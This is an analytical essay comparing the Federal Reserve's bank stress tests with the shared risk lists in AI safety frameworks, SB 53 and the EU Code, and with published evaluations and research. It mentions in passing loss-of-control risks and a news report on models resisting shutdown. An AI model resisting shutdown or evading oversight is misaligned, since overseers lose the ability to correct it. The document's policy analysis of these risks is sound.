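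The correlation rose by 0.08 to 0.10 more among the tested banks than among the untested ones, or by 0.067 more after adjusting for size, debt and the year. That is a large effect compared with the average correlation of 0.13 from 1995 to 2020. But in the simplest comparison, the correlation rose by about 0.29 among the tested banks and 0.19 among the untested ones, so roughly two-thirds of the increase also occurred at banks that never took the test. Something else was making American banks more alike, and it could have affected large banks more than small ones.

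Gandhi and Purnanandam consider several other explanations for the rise. The Fed's huge bond purchases began in 2008, too early to explain a break in 2013, and also affected untested banks. Index funds grew in every industry. These are fair replies, though a fund that buys banks in proportion to their size will mostly hold tested ones. Bank size looks like a weaker explanation, because the rise occurred among tested banks both above and below $50 billion. According to the abstract of a later version, which the Institute of Economic Growth (2024) published for a seminar, the effect was especially strong at smaller tested banks, such as regional ones.

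Other new rules for large banks are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Boston Fed economists Bräuning and Fillat (2020) ended the data for their study, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending and Its Macroeconomic Consequences*, in 2016 because new international capital standards were taking effect and could have confounded the results, but Gandhi and Purnanandam's data run to 2020.

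They also look at banks that did badly, because a failure gives that one bank a stronger reason to change, while a new law or a change in interest rates affects many banks at once. Six banks in their sample failed a test and two passed only with conditions. Afterwards, these eight banks' correlation with the other tested banks rose by about 0.04 more than expected. This is better evidence that the test itself matters, but it comes from only eight banks. Bräuning and Fillat found that banks with poor results tended to have unusual portfolios beforehand, and an unusual bank may move back towards the average without regulatory pressure.

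The test results also converged. Among 18 large banks, the spread (standard deviation) of their lowest capital ratios in the scenario fell from over two percentage points in 2013 to just over one in 2018. The banks also came to hold more similar assets and have more similar sources of income. Their shares responded more alike to five of six variables used in the scenarios, including bond returns, mortgage rates and inflation. The exception was house prices, which is odd because much of the 2008 crisis began with mortgages.

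### Did banks take more of the untested risk?

A common test would be expected to make banks more alike on the risks it covers, and that may be harmless. The more important question for shared AI criteria is what happened to the risks that the scenario omits. Gandhi and Purnanandam couldn't observe a hidden risk directly, so they built a stand-in. They extracted the main movement shared by 12 economic series from the Fed's scenarios, such as unemployment and mortgage rates. They then combined portfolios of American shares into one whose returns had no correlation with that movement, and measured how strongly each bank's shares moved with this combined portfolio.

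After 2013, tested banks' exposure to this portfolio rose by about 0.0012 more than that of untested banks, a statistically significant difference in the direction the model predicts. But untested banks' exposure also rose, by 0.0029, and tested banks had started 0.0023 lower. By these estimates, tested banks closed only about half of the gap and remained less exposed. The portfolio is also an imperfect stand-in for the untested factor. The common movement accounts for about 80% of the variation in the 12 series, and some of the remaining 20% could be part of the supposedly untested factor. Nor does the portfolio correspond to a specific risk, such as one kind of loan. The evidence that banks became more alike is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they took on more of the risk the test left out.

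### Which loans banks cut

Bräuning and Fillat used confidential records of nearly every large business loan at the banks the Fed tests, information that share prices can't provide. They followed 19 banks from 2011 to 2016 and scored how similarly pairs of banks divided their assets. Similarity rose by more than 5% among tested banks and hardly changed among large untested ones. In the year after a test, the banks with the worst results shifted their mix of assets towards that of the other banks, especially the best performers.

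Bräuning and Fillat compared loans from different banks to the same company in the same quarter, to rule out the possibility that good borrowers had simply looked for new lenders. If one bank cuts its lending and another doesn't, the company's own demand for credit can't be the reason. They also estimated which kinds of loan added most to losses in the scenario. The 25% of banks with the largest losses cut those kinds by about five percentage points more than their other loans. These included loans to companies with low credit ratings and loans in industries that do badly in the scenario.

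These banks lent less to borrowers that look risky in the scenario but didn't lend more to those that look safe, so their loan books shifted towards safe-looking loans only because they made fewer risky-looking ones. Companies that depended on these banks could replace only part of the lost credit and cut their investment. On this evidence, the test mostly made banks cautious about the risks it covered. Bräuning and Fillat warn that unmeasured risks could build up, but they didn't test whether the banks took more of them.

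They did find that each bank's business loans became more varied while the banking system's became less so. A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose there are three banks of equal size, and one lends only to oil companies, one only to shops and one only to factories. All three then adopt the same mix, with 60% for factories and 20% for each of the others. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares, falls from 1 to 0.44 for each bank but rises from 0.33 to 0.44 for the three together. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see an improvement at each.

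More concentration needn't mean more danger. As Bräuning and Fillat say, banks may have been concentrating on safer borrowers.

### Safer banks and shared failures

The Fed wanted the tests to ensure that large banks could keep lending in a severe recession, and by that standard they have a good record. Bräuning and Fillat credit the current method with an "extraordinary increase" in the capital banks hold against losses. Michael Barr, a governor of the Fed, makes the same case in Orrick's *Fed's Barr calls for preserving 'dynamism' and 'credibility' in bank stress testing* (2025), a law firm's summary of his speech. Gandhi and Purnanandam don't dispute this, and they make no claim about whether the tests did more good than harm. They worry that each bank may fail less often but in the same year as the others, when few healthy buyers remain for the assets that failing banks must sell.

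In an invented example, ten banks that face no stress test each have a 4% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest. With a common test, each has a 1% chance of failing by itself, and there is also a 1% chance that one shock brings down all ten. The expected number of failures falls from 0.4 a year to 0.2, but the chance that at least five banks fail in the same year rises from about 1 in 46,000 to 1 in 100. The test is a clear gain if the damage is proportional to the number of failures, but it may be a loss if the failure of half the system is hundreds of times worse than a single failure.

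For AI, the answer depends on the kind of harm. A criminal seeking help with fraud needs only one developer with weak safeguards, so it does little good if other developers guard well against fraud and neglect a different risk. Emotional dependence harms users one at a time, so the total damage is mostly the sum of the harm to each user. Shared gaps matter more where one company's model is supposed to catch the errors of another's. If a hospital checks a diagnosis with two models and both developers neglected the same weakness, the second check adds much less protection than it seems to.

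### Keeping the models secret

The Fed has long worried that banks would adapt to its test too well. In a 2017 notice that Gandhi and Purnanandam quote, the Fed warned that releasing every detail of its models could "increase correlations in asset holdings among the largest banks". During the years that Bräuning and Fillat studied, it didn't disclose its models at all, and it published the scenarios only afterwards.

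Banks converged even though the details of the Fed's models were hidden. Bräuning and Fillat's model shows how this could happen, because banks that share roughly the same beliefs about the Fed's models will make similar changes without coordinating. Banks can learn from their results each year, and some reportedly hire consultants who used to work at the Fed. As the theory of secret tests suggests, hiding the details therefore does little to broaden firms' attention when everyone knows the general subject. Because the models were hidden, neither study can show how much worse convergence would be if they were public, although Gandhi and Purnanandam conclude that disclosure has a downside.

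Banks object to secrecy because the results determine how much capital each must hold. Their trade groups sued the Fed in December 2024. According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), the two sides agreed to pause the case after the Fed said it would disclose its models and invite comments on them. The Fed proposed the changes in October 2025. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by one of the groups that sued, quoted Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, as complaining of "limited transparency" and results that swung unreasonably from year to year. Barr cast the only vote against the proposal, predicting "overly optimistic projections" and gaming by banks.

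In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze each bank's capital requirement until 2027 so that it could first revise its models in light of public comments. Barr (2026) also objected, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, that opening the models to comment "would cause the tests to stagnate", and said this was already happening. Another governor, whose remarks appear in FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, conceded that early publication could lead banks to rearrange their assets. She thought the freeze removed most of that danger for the year, and she wanted the Fed to try extra scenarios covering a wider range of shocks.

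Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' total capital fell less in the June test's scenario than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020. The banks may have been stronger, or they may have learned how to do well on the test. The test may also have been easier, since Barr had complained that changes to the models made it less severe.

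On 30 September 2026 the Fed adopted the reforms by six votes to one. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed will ask for public comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The fullest account is Bao (2026), *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, in Chinese. The averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects it to help halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their overall level much. Barr, again the only dissenter, said the changes would weaken both the test and the banks.

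Bloomberg's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr had already suggested an alternative, which was to stop using the results to set capital levels. Banks would then gain less by arranging their assets around the test, and the Fed could change it more freely. Bao reports a similar view from Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, who thinks the Fed should use the test to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions rather than to set capital. AI overseers following this approach would keep a few fixed requirements for the gravest dangers and run separate, changeable tests with no automatic penalty. The drawback is that a developer can ignore a finding that carries no penalty.

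The final rules add some variety. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. A bank that rearranges its assets to do well in one could still fail the other.

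## Developers' safety frameworks compared with the required list

AI companies report their safety work in less detail than banks report their loans. The nearest equivalent to a bank's loan reports is a developer's safety framework. If developers fit their work to the shared criteria, we would expect their frameworks to cover the required risks and little else, and to change when the requirements change.

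### What five developers cover

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety frameworks, one voluntary and one written to comply with the law. Comparing a company's two frameworks gives some idea of which risks it includes only because a regulator asks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. Its July version has thresholds for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned systems (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) that could commit sabotage in sensitive settings, and for models that could automate research, especially AI research. It has no threshold for cyberattack, which both California's law and the European Code name, or for manipulation. Anthropic wants to limit the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and to meet other legal requirements in separate documents. One of these, the Frontier Compliance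 Framework, has tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for sabotage and loss of control, and for manipulation, according to Anthropic's transparency page (2026).

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and the European Code. It covers the Code's four risks and uses California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

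The table compares these four documents with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's June framework (2026). A threshold here is a published level of capability or risk that calls for closer review or stronger safeguards.

| Framework | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
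| Anthropic, voluntary (July 2026) | Chemical and biological thresholds | Absent | Threshold | Threshold | Absent |
| Anthropic, compliance (as described in July 2026) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Not a separate category | Threshold |
| OpenAI, voluntary (April 2025) | Chemical and biological thresholds | Threshold | Research only | Threshold | Absent |
| OpenAI, compliance (May 2026) | Chemical and biological thresholds | Threshold | Provisional threshold | Threshold, under loss of control | Mentioned only |
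| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Provisional threshold |
| Meta (version 2) | Chemical and biological thresholds | Threshold | Threshold | Not a separate category | Absent |
| xAI (June 2026) | Tests only | Tests only | Tests only | Not a separate category | Mentioned only |

All five developers cover the common core of weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and none has a threshold for discrimination, fraud or emotional dependence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for automated AI research, the only category in the frameworks that neither SB 53 nor the Code lists separately. But automated research is closely related to loss of control, and OpenAI's compliance document puts it under that heading.

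No Chinese developer appears in the table. In November 2025, *Indicator Risk Identification*, part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's scorecard of AI companies, found no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. None of the 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is Chinese.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's April 2025 framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. OpenAI asked for some evaluation in three categories and some research in three more. It asked for neither in the other 18, which include discrimination, fraud and overreliance on AI.

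A company may still work on risks that its framework omits. Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety, election integrity and the emotional effects of AI, but it has published no threshold for any of them. A framework can also address a risk under a different category. xAI trains its models against sycophancy as part of its work on loss of control, although sycophancy is mostly outside the shared criteria.

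### Which came first

Most of the list came from the developers. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The European Code was not final until 10 July 2025, and SB 53 passed that September. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 companies followed Anthropic's example, and lawmakers used the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

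The companies had also borrowed from one another. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as background to its own. Coggins and colleagues report that OpenAI drew on Meta's work for the tests it uses to choose which risks to track. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Emotional dependence that builds up over months would probably not count as "instantaneous or irremediable", and perhaps not as measurable. OpenAI adopted these tests five months before California passed a law that excludes cumulative harm, so the law can't be the reason OpenAI's framework omits such harm.

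Developers had already settled on weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and the laws mostly adopted their choice. This weakens the claim that shared criteria caused the neglect of other risks. Developers are still proposing lists to lawmakers. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that Congress require tests for four categories of risk, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control.

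The laws may have mattered more at companies that were behind. Meta's July 2025 framework had no section on loss of control, but the second version, released after SB 53 passed, added one. The law is only one possible reason, because Meta's models had also become more capable and its competitors already covered the risk.

xAI's record is easier to interpret because it has three dated versions. In August 2025, xAI (2025) divided the risks into malicious use and loss of control. On 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect, xAI issued a new version to comply with the law and kept the same two categories. The June 2026 version has the Code's four risks, which xAI attributes to "early analysis", with a footnote that credits the Code. SB 53 asked for nothing outside xAI's two categories, and its list didn't change. The Code asked for one thing more, manipulation, and xAI added that and nothing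 else.

### Persuasion leaves and manipulation arrives

OpenAI used to rate its models for persuasion risk. Coggins and colleagues note that it released o1 after rating it "medium". The April 2025 framework dropped the category, in an update that *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Neither the final Code nor SB 53 existed yet, so OpenAI didn't drop persuasion to accommodate a new legal requirement. Drafts of the Code that listed manipulation had been public since November 2024, but they evidently didn't persuade OpenAI to keep the category.

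Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the final Code. A representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of tests for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described a study that measured people's attitudes before and after an experiment. The study randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two AI groups, which differed in how explicitly the researchers had steered the model.

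Other companies added manipulation later, several of them shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) included a threshold for it in February. OpenAI followed with its compliance framework on 28 May, and xAI with its own on 30 June. Anthropic left manipulation out when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but its transparency page included it by 23 July. Meta, which said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, is the only one of the five developers in the table that doesn't mention manipulation in any framework.

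This pattern would be expected if lists influence what developers write. It is better evidence than anything on weapons or cyberattack, where developers acted before the lists did and the danger was growing anyway. But it depends on a single company that didn't sign, Meta, whose framework may have been unlikely to include manipulation anyway.

OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing beforehand. This is plausible, since such a campaign can consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless. xAI mentions manipulation but gives it no section, although it describes safeguards for each of the other three risks. Putting a risk on the required list seems to make developers mention it sooner than it makes them test for it.

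OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all added manipulation to their lists of risks without removing anything. These revisions therefore show no sign of other risks being crowded out, though a developer can lengthen its list without adding staff to work on it.

### The duty to look further

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to look beyond the four risks it names, because its stated aims include protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. Under the first part of Measure 2.1, a developer must list the risks its model could pose, using outside evidence as well as its own. It then analyses the nature of each risk and its sources, such as the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools, to decide which risks are systemic. The second part adds the four named risks, which count as systemic regardless of this analysis.

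Under this search, discrimination in hiring could qualify as a threat to fundamental rights, and widespread emotional dependence as a threat to health. If developers took the duty to search seriously, at least one might have published a risk category beyond the required four by now.

None of the five has done so under the Code. Google DeepMind says it continues to assess whether there are other domains of severe risk, and xAI says it "may identify and assess other risks". OpenAI describes a process for identifying systemic risks, but the resulting list is exactly the Code's four. Meta, which has not signed the Code, holds workshops with experts under its own policy to look for new catastrophic outcomes. METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, also has four main categories, plus any others specific to the model. *Evaluating AI Providers’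 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found in December 2025 that companies concentrated on predefined categories and had no defined process for detecting new threats.

A signatory has little reason to name a fifth risk. xAI's framework lists the work that follows once the company identifies a systemic risk: gathering outside evidence, testing the model, modelling how the harm could happen, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring it after release. The company must then judge whether the risk is acceptable before it goes ahead. A developer that decides a risk isn't systemic avoids all of this. The open-ended duty to look for other risks therefore discourages thorough searches, which take more work and lead to more work afterwards.

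Signatories also report to the EU's AI Office on individual models, and not all of those reports are public, so a company could have identified an extra risk there without putting it in its framework. Martino Lena points out that the Code leaves providers to define what counts as relevant, and proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that it can compare their answers. For Measure 2.1, that comparison would show whether every developer had considered emotional dependence and ruled it out, or none had considered it.

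### SB 53 after a year

California's law gives companies more freedom than the Code does. Singer and colleagues, in their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, call its approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, but lawmakers will learn most about the dangers it already names.

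SB 53 led some companies to publish broader commitments than their voluntary ones. Anthropic's compliance framework for the law includes tiers for cyberattack, which has no threshold in its voluntary policy. OpenAI accepted a much lower threshold for serious harm than the one it had set itself. The law did not change xAI's list of risks.

Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step. Much about how it will work is still undecided, including which companies it should apply to, how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. They want California to improve its ability to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention that danger, but three developers already had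 thresholds for automated AI research in their own frameworks.

Because so much is unsettled, the law is probably still too weak to displace much other work, though that may change once the state starts questioning what companies submit.

### Promises and resources

Frameworks also commit developers to less than their tables of thresholds suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions. Coggins and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's April 2025 framework asks for evaluations but doesn't require them, since the chief executive can reject the safety group's advice. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* was still urging OpenAI to remove that power.

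The frameworks also don't show how much work goes into each risk. OpenAI makes its chief executive, or the chief executive's appointee, responsible for resources. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for overseeing whether resources are sufficient, and Meta's Chief AI Officer must make sure that its Director of Alignment and Risk has enough staff, money and computing power. None of these provisions includes a figure. One company could have ten times as many people working on its thresholds as another company with identical ones, and a company could halve its work on fraud or discrimination without changing its framework.

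## What developers test, publish and say about their priorities

A framework lists the dangers a company has promised to watch for. The tests the company publishes with each new model give a little more evidence of where its effort goes. Several groups of researchers have counted these tests, along with companies' research papers and the questions in public benchmarks. These outputs measure effort only roughly. A company can test thoroughly for discrimination and publish nothing, or publish a paragraph about it after little work.

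### Reports that come with a model

The largest count concerns risks that the shared criteria leave out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers published with a model release, the latest from the third quarter of 2025, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It checks them for seven social impacts: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

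A report scored 0 on an impact it didn't cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

Part of that gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They searched for outside evaluations of each impact, so nearly all the outside work they scored contained a result, while a release report scored 0 on every impact it left out. The release reports alone average about 0.56, so the 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published later, which tend to be fuller. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-3.5 without a report, and its fairness results came out a year and a half later.

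The share of release reports that leave out a subject entirely shows omissions more clearly. Half did not cover sensitive content, 59% did not cover environmental costs, 67% bias, 83% privacy and 92% the people who label data and moderate content.

The scores also changed over time. The figures below average the quarterly scores of Reuel and colleagues, weighted by the number of models.

| Release date | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven impacts |
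|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| January–June 2025 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The score for bias fell by more than half between 2022 and the first half of 2025, and the score for environmental costs fell even further. Most scores then rose in the third quarter of 2025. Bias and sensitive content both scored higher than in any quarter since early 2023, though environmental costs did not recover. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so a few careful companies could account for the rise.

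An average can also fall because companies that report little start to release more models. Reuel and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing each company's reporting over time. Meta published detailed results on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

The shared criteria probably did not cause the whole decline, given the dates. The environmental score fell most between 2022 and 2023, largely before the first safety framework appeared. Scores were lowest in the second quarter of 2025, just before the European Code became final and California passed SB 53. They rose in the quarter when both happened, which is the only quarter of data that overlaps with the finished rules. Companies may have moved staff before the rules were finished, though, since they had already made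 voluntary commitments and could read drafts of the Code.

There is no clear pattern across companies either. If promises to guard against weapons and cyberattack drew effort away from social impacts, we might expect developers without safety frameworks to report more on social impacts than those with them. Among developers with frameworks, Google averaged 1.30 across the seven impacts, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI's three models scored zero on all seven. Among Chinese developers for which the Future of Life Institute found no framework, DeepSeek averaged 0.77, Alibaba 0.33 and Z.ai 0.29. These averages include models released before any framework existed, and the companies differ in size, customers and law, so the comparison is weak evidence in either direction.

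A larger limitation for this question is that Reuel and colleagues scored only social impacts and left out joint evaluations with outside bodies in fields such as biosecurity. Their data don't allow a comparison of a developer's reporting on bias and on weapons, so they don't establish even that social impacts are relatively neglected.

### Why companies run the tests they run

In September and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on evaluations to learn the reasons for the scores. Five worked at for-profit companies and the others at universities, nonprofits and a civil society group. One, who works on model design at a company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

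This is the most direct statement of the mechanism from inside the industry. If it is accurate, developers test for a risk that no rule covers only when the test helps sell the product. But the interviewee was explaining why tests get created, and did not say that regulation had moved anyone off other work. The remark is equally consistent with criteria that add tests without displacing others and with criteria that crowd other tests out. It also suggests that requiring a test is an effective way to get one.

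Other interviewees, and the same one on other subjects, gave reasons unrelated to compliance:

- **Politics.** The model designer said that bias wasn't a priority and that "given the current political climate" the company played it down.
- **Reputation.** Someone who develops evaluations at another company called the environment a "touchy subject" on which firms report nothing to avoid looking bad. Fear of embarrassment can also produce more testing. A university researcher said that companies focus on toxic output because it already has a place in their risk management, whereas bias and unequal performance have less to do with reputation.
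- **A lack of usable tests.** An evaluator at a French company described designing new frameworks as "incredibly time consuming". Another pointed out that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than the other impacts.
- **A lack of people.** Someone at a nonprofit mentioned a shortage of researchers.

Of these reasons, the shortage of researchers comes closest to meeting the conditions for crowding out, but the interviewee who raised it works at a nonprofit, not at a company that the frontier laws target. With ten interviewees, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, the study can't show how common any of them is.

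Politics and reputation explain the pattern of decline better than compliance does. Environmental reporting was once fairly detailed, so companies knew how to do it, and they stopped when the numbers became awkward. Reporting on privacy and working conditions was sparse throughout, which Reuel and colleagues attribute to a lack of reliable methods.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that developers and researchers have overlooked two dangers: deskilling, in which people lose abilities they hand over to AI, and addiction to chatbots. They suggest five reasons. Companies concentrate on what the law requires. They also concentrate on what makes a product useful, trustworthy and comfortable. Some harms are easier to identify than others. Researchers prefer problems on which they expect quick progress. Universities follow the industry's interests because companies have the money,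 the computing power and much of the talent. They add in a footnote that the list is incomplete and rests heavily on their own perception.

The rules they have in mind are mostly not the frontier laws. Their examples of regulated risks are discrimination, hate speech, and harmful or illegal content. On their account, laws do steer effort, but partly toward risks that the shared criteria leave out. A company that cuts its work on discrimination in response to SB 53 would still have to obey the laws against discrimination.

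Dependence on chatbots has no such protection, and commercial pressure works against it. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose training assistants to encourage people to disengage, but they see no economic reason for a company to do that. The harm is also hard to test for. A tester can spot a slur in a single reply, but dependence may appear only over many conversations, and neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists AI addiction as a disorder. In the developer's model, these are reasons to expect little work on the uncovered risk even before any overseer arrives. The shared criteria could crowd out at most that small amount.

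### What the research papers cover

Chalkidis and Søgaard also counted keywords on about a dozen topics in the technical documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern from the beginning. Weapons and cyberattacks received more attention in the last two years, and deskilling and addiction received very little throughout.

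Their finding on discrimination does not necessarily conflict with the falling bias scores, because the two studies measure different things. A keyword search detects any mention of a subject, so it would show no change if a report replaced detailed results with one vague sentence. On the scale that Reuel and colleagues used, the same report would drop from 3 to 1.

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from four major groups of AI conferences. These conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025, of which more than 2,000 concerned safety. Ten concerned threats to users' thinking or mental health. Two of the ten were about addiction, and none was about deskilling. Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, but even five times as many would be under 3% of the safety papers.

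The total number of safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025. False information and discrimination were the largest subjects in the count, and misuse, which includes weapons and cyberattack, came third with substantially fewer papers. Researchers therefore don't necessarily neglect risks outside the shared criteria. Frontier laws name neither discrimination nor emotional dependence, but researchers give discrimination a great deal of attention and emotional dependence almost none.

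In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research by companies and universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided credit for joint papers among the institutions involved. Company research increasingly concentrated on two pre-release subjects, training models to behave as intended and testing them. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

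They then used keywords to find papers on risks that arise once people are using a product, such as persuasion, misinformation, and errors in medicine or finance. These made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The table shows four of the categories, measured in papers per 1,000 papers on generative AI.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
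| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Behaviour, such as sycophancy, persuasion and addictive features | 4 | 4 |

Companies did more work than universities on accuracy, which customers notice, and less on misinformation, whose victims are often not customers. This agrees with the earlier finding that builders of AI agents attended most to risks to the product itself. The last row includes about six company papers, none of which covered addiction or forming relationships with chatbots.

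No frontier regulator inspects universities, so they offer a rough check on whether oversight explains why companies publish so little on behaviour. They too published very little, which suggests that something other than oversight keeps researchers away from the subject. But if universities follow the industry, as Chalkidis and Søgaard believe, pressures on companies could indirectly shape university research too. University researchers also lack the records of real conversations that such studies need.

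The period studied ended in March 2025, before the European Code was final and before SB 53 passed, so companies were already leaving these subjects alone when no law named weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a tradition of thought about unlikely catastrophes caused by the model itself. Their explanation is a serious rival to the claim about shared criteria, because the same outlook could have produced both the narrow research and the narrow list of risks in the laws. People who share that outlook helped build the leading companies' safety teams, and the companies' frameworks became a foundation for the laws.

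A count of papers is also a poor measure of a company's safety work. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, which report a model's safety tests. They also cite reporting that Google DeepMind has held back research for competitive reasons. A company that stopped publishing on misinformation could still employ the same people to fight it.

### Listed dangers with few public tests

When the Code arrived, the benchmarks that developers cite most often contained almost no tests for the listed dangers. Such tests should be plentiful if checks pull effort towards those dangers. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, reviewed the documents of five large developers to see which benchmarks they used. They chose five that could bear on the Code's risks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test of expert knowledge. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions.

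There were too many questions to sort by hand, so Prandi and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each one with the capabilities and tendencies that the Code mentions. The model's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. The Code has no table matching these capabilities and tendencies to its four main risks, so the researchers then matched them themselves.

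| Risk in the Code | Share of questions | What the questions mostly test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | False statements and bias |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1.7% | Harmful use of abilities in general, and lawbreaking |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Lawbreaking |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | Knowledge of ethical theories |

The first figure greatly overstates how much testing covers manipulation. It includes more than 100,000 questions labelled as tests for invented facts, most of them exam questions that a model can simply get wrong. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Just 31 tested offensive cyber skills and 17 tested knowledge of weapons. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

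Discrimination, which the Code doesn't list among its four risks, accounted for 56,249 questions, or 29% of the total. Almost all came from one benchmark, BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. Judged by public questions alone, the risks the Code covers were the neglected ones. Prandi and colleagues argue that the dominance of invented facts, bias and unreliability "crowds out" the testing of other dangers. They have no more evidence for this than others have for the reverse, because a count at one moment shows only each risk's share of the questions, not whether testing for one risk displaces testing for another.

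The number of questions is a particularly bad measure of effort. A company can download BBQ and run all 58,492 questions with little effort, while a single laboratory study of whether a model helps novices with biology needs staff, equipment and months of work. Developers also keep detailed questions about weapons private, because publishing them could help people who want to cause harm. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out the specialised and often confidential tests that companies commission from outside evaluators.

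Their study therefore gives little evidence of how developers divide their effort, but it helps explain why the visible record can mislead. Public benchmarks reflect what academics could measure with few resources some years ago. An outsider who relied on them would conclude that the industry cared about bias and ignored bioweapons, while one who relied on safety frameworks would conclude the opposite.

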